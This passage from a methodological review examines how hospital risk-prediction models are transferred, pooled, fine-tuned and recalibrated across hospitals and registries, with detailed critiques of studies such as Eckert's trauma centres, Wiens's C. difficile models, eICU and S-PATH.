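Eckert suggests two causes. Transferred patients may differ from those who arrive directly, and at 14 of the centres they were significantly older. Their first measurements at the trauma centre also come later. Eckert cites a study in which the average time between trauma transfers was 186 minutes. A blood pressure taken three hours after an injury, perhaps after treatment elsewhere, relates differently to a patient's risk than one taken on arrival from the roadside. This would be relationship shift caused by timing. Because Eckert looked at several characteristics of the centres to explain the results, this pattern needs a test on new hospitals. The small centres that Eckert had expected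 to gain most did not consistently do so.

Much of the benefit disappeared when Eckert refitted the models to maximise AUROC instead of F1. Pooling with eICU then beat all the local-only models at 6 centres, down from 12, and beat the local-only model with shared variables at 9, down from 24. One likely reason is the cut-off, which affects F1 but not AUROC. Eckert chose the cut-off using half of the centre's patients for a pooled model, but only a fifth for a local-only model. At a centre with 40 deaths, that is about 20 deaths compared with 8. Some of the apparent gain from eICU may therefore have come from a better-chosen cut-off.

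### Fine-tuning with thousands of target patients

To predict risk for a rare operation, a hospital might also borrow data from other operations. Bonde, Bonde and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the value of deep neural networks for postoperative complication prediction*, tested this for pancreaticoduodenectomy, a major operation that removes the head of the pancreas. The source and target data both came from NSQIP files for 2002 to 2018, so the experiment transferred a model between procedures, not to a single hospital.

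Researchers trained a neural network on about 5.87 million operations of all kinds to predict death and 18 complications. They then fine-tuned it on 13,632 pancreatic operations and compared it with models trained only on the pancreatic operations. The test set had 2,000 pancreatic patients, 40 of whom died.

| Model | Mean AUROC, 18 complications | AUROC, death |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on all operations | 0.669 | 0.648 |
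| The same network, fine-tuned | 0.668 | 0.678 |
| Network trained on pancreatic operations only | 0.623 | 0.661 |
| Random forest trained on pancreatic operations only | 0.635 | 0.672 |

The network trained on the large source and then fine-tuned beat the network trained only on pancreatic operations for 17 of the 19 outcomes. Part of that gain reflects how poorly neural networks do on small samples, since the random forest trained on the same pancreatic patients came closer to the fine-tuned network. For death, the two performed almost equally.

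Fine-tuning did not improve the average score for complications, possibly in part because the general training data already contained nearly 13,000 pancreatic operations, about as many as the fine-tuning set. The scores for the rarest outcomes mean very little. For example, only five test patients had a stroke, and the four models' AUROCs for stroke ranged from 0.58 to 0.74.

Bonde and colleagues also report that all their models predicted complications better than the College's risk calculator, which had an AUROC of 0.524. This comparison is unfair to the calculator in two ways. The calculator's AUROC is for a single prediction of any complication, whereas the networks' is an average over 18 separate predictions. The networks also used the length of the operation, one of their three most influential variables, which nobody knows when a patient is deciding whether to have surgery. For death,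 the calculator's AUROC was 0.667, about the same as the networks'.

A more convincing case for fine-tuning comes from heart failure. In *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* (2026), researchers trained a neural network on national primary-care records in the United Kingdom and moved it to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used 40% of the hospital's 21,767 heart failure patients, about 8,700, for fine-tuning and the other 13,000 for testing. They compared the UK network without fine-tuning, the same network trained from scratch on the 8,700, and the fine-tuned network. For death within 36 months, the fine-tuned network had the best C-index, a version of the AUROC for survival times, at 0.802 (95% interval 0.789 to 0.816). It was also better calibrated across the whole range of risk.

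This design compares all three approaches, uses a large test set and checks calibration. The source data came from primary care and the target was a hospital, so the shift was probably larger than between a registry and one of its member hospitals. The 8,700 patients are far more than most hospitals have for one disease, but still few for training a large network from scratch. A penalised regression on the same patients would have been a stronger local-only baseline for the fine-tuned network.

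Refitting can also help with a much simpler model. In *Validating predictive models on EHRs data*, refitting an American registry's catheterisation score at one French hospital raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.719.

### Few deaths, many models and little calibration

An experiment of this kind tests every step a hospital would need, from matching the variables to scoring new patients. This is how Eckert found the problem with transferred patients, which a simulation would have included only if somebody had already thought of it. However, such an experiment cannot separate the kinds of shift, and testing at one hospital gives only one observation about hospitals, even if the test set is large. Among Eckert's 30 centres, the same method raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.57 at one and lowered it from 0.49 to 0.31 at another, so an experiment at only one centre could have been misleading.

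The test sets also held few deaths. Eckert's centres averaged 31 each in the test year, and the test set of Millarch and colleagues had 22. Millarch and colleagues, like Bonde and colleagues, tested on patients from the same years as their training patients. Only Eckert tested on a later year, which matches how a hospital would have to use a model.

Trying many models makes the best score look better than it is. Millarch and colleagues trained 51 models for death, including versions that handled the shortage of deaths differently. Of these, 15 used only Danish data and 36 used American data. If all 51 had been equally good and only chance separated their scores, the best would have come from the American-data group about 71% of the time (36/51). The score of 0.988 is therefore weak evidence by itself that the American data helped. The comparisons within each type of model are better evidence,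 because they match one local-only model with one ported and one pooled model, but they are not independent because they all rely on the same 22 deaths.

Calibration is the largest gap. Lorenzi, Millarch, Eckert, Bonde and their colleagues all judged models by how well they ranked patients or by yes/no flags. Some of the training methods would also have badly distorted the predicted risks. Because deaths are rare, Bonde and colleagues multiplied the penalty for missing one by the ratio of survivors to deaths, which was about 48 among their pancreatic patients. A network trained this way tends to multiply each patient's odds of death by that ratio. A patient with the average risk of 2% has odds of about 1 to 48, so the network would predict a risk of about 50%. Millarch and colleagues' best model counted a death about ten times as much as a survival, which would turn a 5% risk into about 34%.

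Intercept recalibration would remove this distortion but leave the AUROC unchanged, so an experiment that reports only AUROCs cannot show the improvement. None of these four groups reported a comparison with a recalibrated registry model, although recalibration had done well in the simulations and the COPD study.

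## Experiments across networks of hospitals

Researchers with data from a whole network can make each hospital the target in turn, as Eckert did with 30 trauma centres, and find out where a method helps and where it fails.

### Each hospital as the target in turn

Wiens and colleagues worked with three hospitals in one American health system. Hospital A has about 180 beds, hospital B about 250, and hospital C, a major teaching hospital, more than 900. Their models estimated, at admission, the chance that a patient would test positive for *C. difficile* during the stay. All were logistic regressions with a penalty on large coefficients, trained on one year's admissions and tested on the next year's. The table gives the number of positive cases available for training and the AUROC of each model.

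| Target | Own cases | Cases at the other two | Local-only | Ported | Pooled, shared variables | Pooled, plus the target's own variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 587 | 0.775 | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| B | 161 | 508 | 0.811 | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.822 |
| C | 426 | 243 | 0.814 | 0.743 | 0.766 | 0.811 |

The last column is the method Wiens and colleagues proposed. It keeps every variable the target hospital records and gives patients from the other hospitals a zero for any variable that only the target has, such as the names of its wards. It then estimates the coefficients of shared variables from patients at all three hospitals and those of target-only variables from the target's patients alone.

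Hospital A had too few cases to train a good model on its own, and outside data helped. In the test year, 94 of its patients tested positive. Flagging the 94 patients with the highest predicted risk would have caught 9 of these cases with the local-only model, 13 with the ported model and 14 with the pooled model.

At hospital C, the ported model did much worse than the local-only model, partly because it lacked 177 variables that C recorded and the other two hospitals did not. These included 95 medicines that patients took at home and 62 locations within the hospital. When Wiens and colleagues retrained the local-only model on the same patients without these variables, its AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.776. The ported model used the same shorter list of variables but was trained on other hospitals' patients, and it scored 0.743. A little over half of its deficit therefore came from the missing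 variables, and the rest came from using different patients with fewer cases among them. Pooling on the shared variables did not make up for the loss, although the pool included all of C's patients.

At Hospital B, a model ported from other hospitals and a model pooled on shared variables both did worse than the local-only model, but a pooled model that kept B's own variables did better. If B had flagged its 157 highest-risk patients, the same number as tested positive that year, it would have caught 26 cases with this pooled model and 20 with the local-only one.

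The ported models for A and B used similar amounts of data, so Wiens and colleagues looked for another reason why porting worked at A but not at B. They trained models on data from one hospital at a time, with equal numbers of patients. Data from C seemed to transfer to A better than data from B did, even though A and B are ten miles apart in the same city and have more variables in common. A model trained on data from A also did better at C than one trained on data from B. Hospital B therefore appears to be the most unusual of the three, and its case mix is consistent with this. It admitted no newborns or maternity patients, who made up 27% of admissions at A and 19% at C, and it treated many more orthopaedic and psychiatric patients.

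Wiens and colleagues also compared small local samples with larger outside ones. At hospitals B and C, a model trained on 5,000 of the hospital's own admissions beat one trained on 10,000 from the other two hospitals. At A, the model trained on outside data did better even when the two samples were the same size. They did not report calibration, but a large baseline shift was unlikely because between 0.7% and 1.1% of patients tested positive at each hospital.

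Suh, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Prediction of Postoperative Mortality in Multi-Institutional Data*, made a similar comparison for 341,007 patients who had non-cardiac surgery at three Korean hospitals. They predicted death in hospital within 30 days from 19 variables known before the operation. They trained the pooled models with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted records without decrypting them, and got almost exactly the same results as with ordinary computation.

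| Target hospital | Patients | Deaths | Local-only AUROC | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asan | 162,184 | 306 | 0.939 | 0.931 | 0.941 |
| Ewha | 131,867 | 316 | 0.952 | 0.934 | 0.957 |
| Seoul National | 46,956 | 156 | 0.942 | 0.919 | 0.929 |

Pooling lowered AUROC only at Seoul National University Hospital, where the local-only model scored higher than every pooled model. Theory suggests this hospital should have gained the most from pooling, because it had the fewest deaths. However, pooling with Asan raised its area under the precision–recall curve from 0.123 to 0.171, while pooling all three hospitals lowered it to 0.113. Its test set had only about 31 deaths, so neither measure is precise.

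One possible cause is how the researchers prepared the data. Each hospital rescaled its variables using its own averages and standard deviations because it couldn't see the other hospitals' records. Recorded blood glucose averaged 198 mg/dL at Ewha, with a very wide spread, compared with 111 at Seoul National. A glucose of 141 would therefore be one standard deviation above average at Seoul National but slightly below average at Ewha. A pooled model would treat patients with the same glucose differently depending on their hospital, which amounts to a relationship shift created by the data preparation.

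### One model at 23 new hospitals

A small hospital may have no network to join, in which case it would have to use a model trained elsewhere. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) tested this approach in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, with data from eICU, the intensive care database that Eckert used as a source. They took 50,106 stays at 46 hospitals, each with at least 500 stays. They trained one logistic regression on half of the hospitals to predict death in hospital from 82 variables, mostly first-day measurements, and tested it separately at each of the other hospitals.

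In cross-validation on the training hospitals, the model had an AUROC of 0.854 and an O/E ratio of 0.998, meaning that overall it predicted almost exactly as many deaths as occurred. At the new hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 and the O/E ratio from 0.56 to 1.43. Where the ratio was 0.56, the model predicted about 1.8 times as many deaths as occurred. Cross-validation therefore gave a fair idea of the model's average performance at new hospitals, but not of its performance at any one of them.

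Chance explains some of this spread. A hospital with 500 stays and a death rate of 5% to 10% would have 25 to 50 expected deaths, and its O/E ratio would typically differ from 1 by 0.14 to 0.20 even if the model were right. Among 23 hospitals of that size, a few ratios near 0.7 or 1.3 would not be surprising. But the average hospital in the study had over 1,000 stays, so some of the differences in risk were probably real.

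Johnson and colleagues also tried rescaling each new hospital's variables by its own averages, as Suh and colleagues did, but this made no noticeable difference to either measure. So the rescaling may not be what hurt the pooled models at Seoul National.

### How many local patients it takes to catch up

A ported model predicts better at first, but a local-only model improves as the hospital collects data on more patients. Researchers can plot the performance of both models against the number of local patients to see when, if ever, the local-only model becomes better.

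At the largest of their test hospitals, Johnson and colleagues compared a ported model with local-only models as the amount of local data grew. They set aside 500 patients for testing and supplied the rest 200 at a time, recalibrating the ported model's intercept and slope and training a new local-only model at each step. They repeated this 50 times with the patients in a different order. Recalibration left the ported model's AUROC at 0.849. The local-only model's AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.796 after 2,400 patients, by which point its O/E ratio was close to 1. Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern.

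The local-only model probably improved so slowly because few patients died. Shen and colleagues, who used the same database with somewhat different selection rules, report that only 1.9% of patients at this hospital died, compared with 5% to 10% at the others in their study. At that rate, 2,400 patients include about 46 deaths, very few for estimating 82 coefficients. In theory, the break-even size grows with the number of coefficients, so a simpler local model might have caught up sooner. The hospital might also have done better, as hospital C did, with variables of its own, such as treatments, which Johnson and colleagues left out of both models.

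Desautels reported a much larger reduction in the local data needed in 2017 at the University of California San Francisco Medical Center, using records of 48,249 adult inpatients. A model needed more than 4,000 local patients to pass an AUROC of 0.80 without transfer, but fewer than 220 with it. At that hospital's pace, transfer cuts data collection from about six months to less than ten days. The Modified Early Warning Score, which nurses calculate at the bedside from vital signs, had an AUROC of 0.76. However, if the transferred model was already close to 0.80 before it had any local data, the 220 patients may have added very little.

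In the Korean study, Suh and colleagues started with all of Asan's data and gradually added patients from Ewha. The AUROC at Ewha fell from 0.930 to 0.906 after the first 1,000 patients, then rose to 0.954. Unstable training is a likelier explanation for the initial drop than harm from a little local data, because 1,000 Ewha patients would include only two or three deaths and make up less than 1% of the pool. The final AUROC barely exceeded the 0.952 of Ewha's local-only model. At Seoul National, adding local patients raised the AUROC only from 0.916 to 0.926, still below that of its local-only model.

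The most detailed curves come from *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction* (2024). The researchers trained neural networks on 39,317 patients at 15 intensive care units in Alberta, Canada, then fine-tuned them on 1% to 100% of the training data from one Boston hospital, where 1% is about 250 patients. They compared each fine-tuned network with a network of the same design and a simple regression (logistic regression for yes/no outcomes and the lasso for lengths of stay), both trained only on the Boston data.

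| Outcome in Boston | Share of local data at which fine-tuning beat both local-only models | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1% to 50% | The local-only network won at 75% and 100% |
| Acute kidney injury | 5% to 75% | Both local-only models won at 1%, and the network at 100% |
| Length of intensive care stay | 25% to 100% | The lasso won at 5% and 10% |
| Length of hospital stay | 25% to 100% | The lasso won at 1% and 5% |

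For predicting death, transfer helped until the hospital had plenty of its own data, as theory predicts. For predicting length of stay, it helped only once the hospital had thousands of patients. This is probably because the networks for length of stay had seven hidden layers, and fine-tuning that many weights on a few hundred patients is less reliable than fitting a lasso. Overall, fine-tuning did better in 45 of 56 comparisons, but in only 3 of the 8 that used 1% of the data, where a small hospital would most need it.

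Even these gains depend on the measure. The researchers scored the yes/no models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags and the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. With 1% of the data, the fine-tuned network scored 0.674 for death, the local-only network 0.664 and logistic regression 0.582. But logistic regression often had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned networks, so much of its disadvantage may have come from a poorly chosen cut-off. The researchers also trained on data altered to contain equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, which would make the predicted risks far too high, and they did not test calibration.

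The two populations also differed greatly. In Alberta, 87% of patients were on a mechanical ventilator and 40% received norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, compared with 52% and 11% in Boston. Ventilator use is a weaker sign of how ill a patient is in a unit where almost everyone is on one.

Fine-tuning can also fall short where local data are plentiful. In 2025, researchers took a network that predicts death within a year and transferred it between Spanish and British health records, with about 1.5 million people aged 65 or over in each country. Fine-tuning improved its performance in the new country by 2% to 16% and made it better calibrated, but it still performed 14% to 20% worse than a network trained there from the start. With that much local data, an adapted model ought to match a local one, so fine-tuning probably changed the network too little.

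### Borrowing from other outcomes

A hospital can also improve a prediction model by first training it on a different outcome in its own records. In the Alberta study, the researchers trained a network to predict death, then fine-tuned it to predict kidney injury or length of stay in the same units. The fine-tuned models beat the local-only models in 55 of 56 comparisons, a better record than when the researchers transferred models of the same outcome from Alberta to Boston. They concluded that different outcomes within a population may have more in common than the same outcome does across populations.

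The comparison gives this approach an advantage, however, because the first stage used every Alberta training patient, even when the second stage used only 1% of them. In a quarter of the 56 comparisons, death was also both the first and the second outcome, so these tested little more than the benefit of the full dataset. The result applies to a hospital with many patients and one rare or newly recorded outcome, rather than to a small hospital, which has few patients for any outcome.

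*Structured Transfer Learning for Survival Risk Stratification in Data-Sparse Clinical Cohorts* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the two kinds of borrowing. Its targets were small groups of patients rather than hospitals. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, the source was 150,093 White participants and the target was 2,534 Asian participants. In intensive care records, the source was 15,997 White patients and the target was 672 Asian patients.

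Each dataset had nine outcomes, such as stroke, heart failure and death. Yu and colleagues first fitted all nine together on the source data, assuming that the coefficients for every outcome are mixtures of a few common patterns. They then added a penalised correction estimated from target patients, much like the second step of two-step shrinkage. The average C-index was 0.766 in UK Biobank and 0.658 in intensive care, compared with 0.733 and 0.628 for an ordinary survival regression fitted to the target alone. Pooling the groups or applying the source model directly helped for some outcomes and hurt for others.

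The ordinary regression had no penalty, which makes it a weak baseline for such small groups. Yu and colleagues measured only how well the models ranked patients, and they say the method needs further testing before anyone uses it to predict actual risks.

### Choosing which hospitals to borrow from

A hospital would want to know whether a source's data will help or hurt before collecting it. Shen and colleagues studied this with 12 large hospitals from eICU, using 1,500 training stays and 400 test stays from each to predict death.

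They first proved a lemma that adding a hospital does not bring a pool closer to the target if the new hospital differs from the target more than the enlarged pool does, by a large enough margin. The margin is necessary because mixing can bring a pool closer to the target than any of its parts. For example, if half of the target's patients are over 65, a source with only younger patients and a source with only older ones are both poor matches, but an equal mix of the two matches the target's share of patients over 65. The lemma covers only similarity, and a less similar pool can still give better predictions because it has more patients.

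The effect of adding one hospital's data varied with the target hospital. Adding data from hospital 443 to a logistic regression raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Sources that did well when the model trained on them alone also tended to help when added to the target's data. The correlation between the two effects was 0.47, so one accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

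A hospital can't use that correlation to choose a source, since it would need to obtain the source data and train a model first. Shen and colleagues looked for a measure that was easier to obtain. They trained a classifier to tell source patients from target patients, then averaged its predicted probability that each source patient came from the source. A score near 0.5 means the two groups are hard to tell apart, and a score near 1 means they are very different. Models tended to do worse at the target when the source had a higher score, but the correlation was only −0.30. The correlation was the same whether or not the classifier used the outcomes, so a hospital could compute the score before recording any deaths. Differences in age, sex, race or death rates did not significantly predict how well a source would work.

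They then tested the score at two hospitals as a way to choose which other hospitals' data to add. At one, a logistic regression trained on local data alone had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the others left it at 0.842. These differences are small for a test set of 400 patients, with perhaps 20 to 40 deaths.

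The rule also ranked the same three hospitals as most similar to both targets, and two of the three least similar hospitals were the same. One of those two was the hospital where only 1.9% of patients died. The score may identify hospitals that are unusual in general, without finding the best match for a particular target. Avoiding unusual hospitals is still useful, but it is a weaker form of selection than matching hospitals to each target.

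A higher AUROC did not mean that every group of patients benefited. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals reduced the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served demographic groups from 0.33 to 0.05, but at the other hospital the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.45. Shen and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the small number of patients in some groups.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Source Heterogeneity for Cluster-Structured Transfer Learning*, compared hospitals by their models instead of their patients. They used demographics and past diagnoses to predict suicide attempts over one year among 636,758 adults treated at Connecticut's 27 hospitals. The median hospital had 65 patients who attempted suicide, and the lowest had 12.

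Their method first tests whether adding each source hospital improves predictions for held-out patients at the target, and it drops those that don't. It then groups hospitals with similar coefficients into clusters. The target's model starts from all the remaining hospitals, moves towards those in the target's own cluster, and finally moves towards the target's own data. Each step corrects a smaller difference but has fewer patients to estimate it from. Yin and colleagues made every hospital the target in turn:

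| Method | Median AUROC | Lowest hospital | Highest hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 0.753 | 0.442 | 0.851 |
| Transfer without clusters | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.852 |
| Transfer with weighted sets of hospitals | 0.795 | 0.596 | 0.852 |
| Transfer with clusters | 0.796 | 0.568 | 0.864 |

Transfer with clusters beat the local-only model at 25 of the 27 hospitals, and the gains were largest at hospitals with few cases. At the smallest hospital, with 15 attempts, the AUROC rose from 0.442, worse than guessing, to 0.759. The clusters themselves added less, since weighting different sets of hospitals without clusters gave nearly the same median.

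Clustering also seems to have hurt the hospital with the lowest rate of attempts. The model trained only on that hospital's data gave every patient the same risk, for an AUROC of 0.5. Transfer with clusters raised this only to 0.568, which Yin and colleagues say is too low for clinical use. The method without clusters scored at least 0.598 at every hospital, so it must have done better at this one.

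A map of which hospitals borrowed from each other showed two communities, one of 14 hospitals with attempt rates from 0.21% to 1.07% and one of 13 with rates from 0.07% to 0.39%. The state's two largest health systems each had hospitals in both. Wiens and colleagues likewise found that the nearer hospital was not the better source, so belonging to the same system or city seems to be a poor guide to which hospitals to borrow from. One hospital could borrow from only two others, and its coefficients stayed close to those estimated from its own data.

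A past suicide attempt or self-harm, bipolar disorder, depression and alcohol problems each raised the predicted risk at all 27 hospitals. This suggests that relationship shift between these hospitals was mostly a difference in how strong the effects were. But the method pulls hospitals' coefficients towards each other, which accounts for some of this agreement.

Yin and colleagues did not report calibration, though suicide attempt rates varied about fifteenfold between hospitals. At a cut-off that flagged 10% of the patients who did not attempt suicide, transfer with clusters identified 53% of those who did at the median hospital, compared with 45% for the local-only model. Even so, fewer than 2% of the flagged patients attempted suicide.

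Selecting whole hospitals as data sources discards every patient at the hospitals left out. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted learning via probabilistic subpopulation matching*, propose matching groups of patients instead. Suppose a severe infection greatly raises the risk of long COVID in children with chronic illnesses but hardly affects it in other children. If 80% of the patients at one hospital and 20% at another are chronically ill, the average effect of severity will differ between the hospitals. Comparing the hospitals' models might then lead researchers to reject one as a source, even though severity has the same effect within each group of children at both hospitals.

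Liu and colleagues' method uses patients' health before infection to estimate the probability that each child belongs to each group, then borrows information from all hospitals within each group. A patient who could belong to either group counts partly in both. In simulations, the method predicted more accurately than standard transfer or a local-only model. It assumes that the analyst knows the number of groups and that patients in the same group have nearly the same coefficients at every hospital. Differences in care between hospitals could break the second assumption. They studied the method only in theory and simulation, so it is unclear how often real hospitals differ in this way.

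### When a model can recognise the hospital

Adding training data from a second hospital can harm a model even when it must also predict for that hospital's patients. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *When More is Less*, using chest X-rays rather than tabular registry data. They treated four public collections as four hospitals and trained neural networks to detect each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For every pair of hospitals, they compared a network trained on one with a network trained on both, and tested each on patients from both.

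The study divided the test patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and judged each network by its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy in the group where it did worst. Adding training images from the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, or 43%. When the study kept the total number of training images the same, it fell in 51% of cases, so some of the benefit in the other cases came from having more images.

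The cause was usually that the network used signs of the hospital as a shortcut for detecting disease. X-rays carry traces of the scanner and the hospital's procedures, and pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images from one hospital and 1.3% of those from another. A network trained on both can therefore learn to raise its estimate of the probability of pneumonia when an image looks like it came from the first hospital. This improves its predictions for patients with pneumonia at the first hospital and patients without it at the second, but worsens them for everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. Removing images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals often helped, but not always. Extra data almost always improved the detection of enlarged hearts, which are easier to see, but often worsened the detection of pneumonia.

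The 43% figure probably overstates the danger for a hospital that wants risk estimates for its own patients. If a disease is rarer there, a model should give its patients lower risks, and at a fixed cut-off it will miss a larger share of those who have the disease. Adding a local intercept deliberately makes the same adjustment. The problem is more serious when a model will be used at a hospital outside the pool, where the cues it learned may indicate a different level of risk. Tabular data can also contain such cues, for example ward names or a laboratory test that only one hospital orders.

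### Pretrained models for small hospitals

A *foundation model* is a large network trained on a broad collection of data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. In medicine, one kind learns from the health records of many patients, and a hospital then fine-tunes it. A tabular foundation model, like the pretrained networks that Ebrahim tested, learns from artificial datasets instead. To make predictions for a new dataset, it takes examples from that dataset as input. Either kind could reduce how many local patients a hospital needs, since much of the learning happens beforehand.

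Researchers took the first approach when they moved a heart failure model from British records to a Boston hospital, but they fine-tuned it on about 8,700 local patients. This was also a fairly easy transfer, because the two groups of patients in *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* were alike in age, smoking, and rates of diabetes, lung disease and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat).

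The Alberta researchers have published their pretrained networks for other intensive care units to use, and they suggest that a unit with only about 200 patients could benefit. Their results at that size were mixed, with 3 wins in 8 comparisons, so a unit that tries the networks should also fit a penalised regression to its own patients' data and compare the two.

Tabular foundation models have a different limitation: the artificial tables they are trained on contain no information about how patients fare after surgery or in intensive care, so all the medical evidence has to come from the local patients. A small hospital could include registry patients in the model's input alongside its own, but it would then face the same choices about pooling as with any other model.

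## Registry models checked at the hospitals that use them

Many hospitals use models trained elsewhere, and some have compared the predictions with their own patients' outcomes. These checks cover far more hospitals than the transfer experiments. But most of them test the outside model without training a local one for comparison, so they seldom show whether the hospital could have done better.

### The NSQIP risk calculator

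The most thorough check of the calculator's calibration used the College's own records of nearly 3 million patients from 2010 to 2014. Researchers fitted equations for 11 outcomes to a random 60% of the records, used another 20% to estimate a correction, and tested the result on the last 20%. The uncorrected equations ranked patients by risk very well, but they slightly overestimated risk for the safest and the sickest patients and slightly underestimated it for those in between. Adjusting the predictions with a smooth curve removed this pattern. Most of the remaining errors were not statistically significant, although with nearly 600,000 test patients even small errors usually would have been.

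This is strong evidence about NSQIP hospitals as a group but weak evidence about any one of them. A random split puts patients from the same hospitals and years in both the training and the test data, and the overall O/E ratio combines all the hospitals. If the equations predicted 20% too many deaths at half of the hospitals and 20% too few at the other half, the overall ratio could still be 1. Johnson and colleagues found something similar in intensive care. Their model's overall ratio was close to 1, but the ratios at new hospitals varied widely.

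Checks at single hospitals are usually much smaller. Bucher et al. (2025), in *Predictive value of the American college of surgeons “surgical risk calculator”*, compared the calculator's predictions with the outcomes of 90 patients who had abdominoplasty, breast reduction or breast reconstruction at Hannover Medical School in Germany. They split the results into 16 subgroups by operation and type of complication. The AUROC was below 0.7 in all but one subgroup. The exception was severe complications after breast reconstruction with a flap of abdominal tissue, where it was 0.727. They concluded that the calculator performed poorly.

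That conclusion is too strong for most of the results. Only 16 patients had any complication, and one of the four operations had just ten patients, so the AUROCs are nearly useless. (The four groups also add up to 100 patients instead of 90.) The calibration results are weak for a different reason. Bucher et al. measured calibration with the Brier score, which depends heavily on how common the outcome is. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. If 5% of patients have a complication, a model that gives everyone a risk of zero scores 0.05, well under the 0.1 that Bucher et al. treated as good.

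The result for length of stay is more convincing. Patients stayed 7 days on average, but the calculator predicted 1.4. A fivefold gap is too large to be chance, and it probably arises because German hospitals keep these patients longer than American ones do. Hospitals outside the United States should probably ignore the calculator's prediction for length of stay.

Bucher et al. report mixed results from other checks. The calculator predicted poorly for liver and pancreas surgery, hysterectomy, and cancer operations in gynaecology and urology. A meta-analysis found that it predicted complications well in colorectal, orthopaedic, cardiothoracic and some other kinds of surgery, although it tended to underestimate risk, by up to 9.8%. One plausible reason is that patients who have the same cancer operation can differ greatly in ways the calculator cannot take into account. It accepts only one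 procedure code per patient and has no inputs for nutrition or earlier radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The College has rebuilt the calculator from newer operations, so Bucher et al.'s description of its data as about 20 years old is out of date.

### Refitting an American heart score in Paris

The IMPACT score estimates the risk of complications when doctors pass a catheter into the heart of a patient with a congenital heart defect. Its developers fitted it to 39,725 procedures in a registry of 74 American centres, and its AUROC was 0.752 on registry patients they had held back. *Validating predictive models on EHRs data* tests it on 2,980 patients at the Necker children's hospital in Paris, of whom 211 had complications. The AUROC there was 0.642 with the original coefficients and 0.719 after the researchers re-estimated them.

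The researchers call this recalibration, but the change in AUROC means that they refitted the coefficients and changed the order in which patients rank by risk. They refitted the model on 70% of the patients, and the results section gives both AUROCs for the other 30%, so 0.719 is a held-out figure. That group had about 890 patients and, at the hospital's usual rate, about 63 complications, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

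The next table compares how much each factor multiplied the odds of a complication in the two versions. The Paris model used a single coefficient for each step up in procedure risk or in poor circulation, so the first two Paris figures show the combined effect of all the steps.

| Factor | Original score | Refitted in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest type of procedure, against the safest | 12.8 | 2.9 |
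| Most signs of poor circulation, against none | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Heart with a single working ventricle | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Clotting disorder | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Kidney failure | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The type of procedure mattered much less in Paris, and a single ventricle mattered more. This looks like relationship shift, since the Paris patients were younger (4.9 years old on average, compared with 9.7 in the registry) and a larger share were newborns. But the data were also collected differently. Trained staff entered the American data using standard definitions, while the Paris researchers used software to extract the type of procedure from doctors' notes. The software found it for only 88% of patients, and the researchers assumed that any missing value was normal. Such errors weaken the link between a predictor and the outcome, so they may explain part of the difference. Refitting improves the predictions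 either way, but if extraction errors are part of the cause, better extraction might improve them more.

Complications occurred in 7.1% of procedures both at the hospital and in the registry, so comparing overall rates would not have shown that the score ranked the hospital's patients poorly. Refitting worked with fewer than 3,000 patients, probably because the researchers had only five coefficients to estimate besides the intercept, with about 30 complications for each. They did not compare the calibration of the original and refitted scores.

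### A transfusion model that ports well

S-PATH predicts whether a patient will need a red blood cell transfusion during surgery. A hospital can use it to decide whose blood to test beforehand, so that compatible blood is ready. Its developers trained it on 3 million NSQIP operations, using decision trees and about 20 variables.

*National Multi-Institutional Validation of a Surgical Transfusion Risk Prediction Model* (2024) covers 1,000,927 operations at 414 NSQIP hospitals. The overall AUROC was 0.910 without local tuning and 0.925 with it. Across hospitals, the median was 0.900, and the middle half ranged from 0.849 to 0.944. That range is about six times as wide as the overall gain from tuning. Some of the variation is chance, because the average hospital contributed only about 2,400 operations. No hospital characteristic examined in the study explained the differences.

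Since S-PATH was trained on NSQIP data, testing it on NSQIP hospitals is a fairly easy test. *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk* (Lou, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested it without retraining on a different registry, which collects electronic records from operating rooms. The test covered 3.3 million operations at 45 American hospitals in 2020 and 2021. The median AUROC was 0.929, and more than three quarters of the hospitals had an AUROC above 0.91.

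Lou and colleagues compared S-PATH with the usual method, in which a hospital looks up how often it has transfused patients having the same procedure. The usual method had a median AUROC of 0.857. When both methods identified 96% of the patients who went on to need blood, S-PATH recommended testing 32.5% of all patients at the median hospital, and the usual method 51.6%. Across all 45 hospitals, S-PATH recommended 631,655 fewer tests. Lou and colleagues seem to have set each hospital's cut-off using the same patients on whom they evaluated the methods. A hospital adopting S-PATH would have to set its cut-off from past patients, and might then identify fewer than 96% of the patients who need blood.

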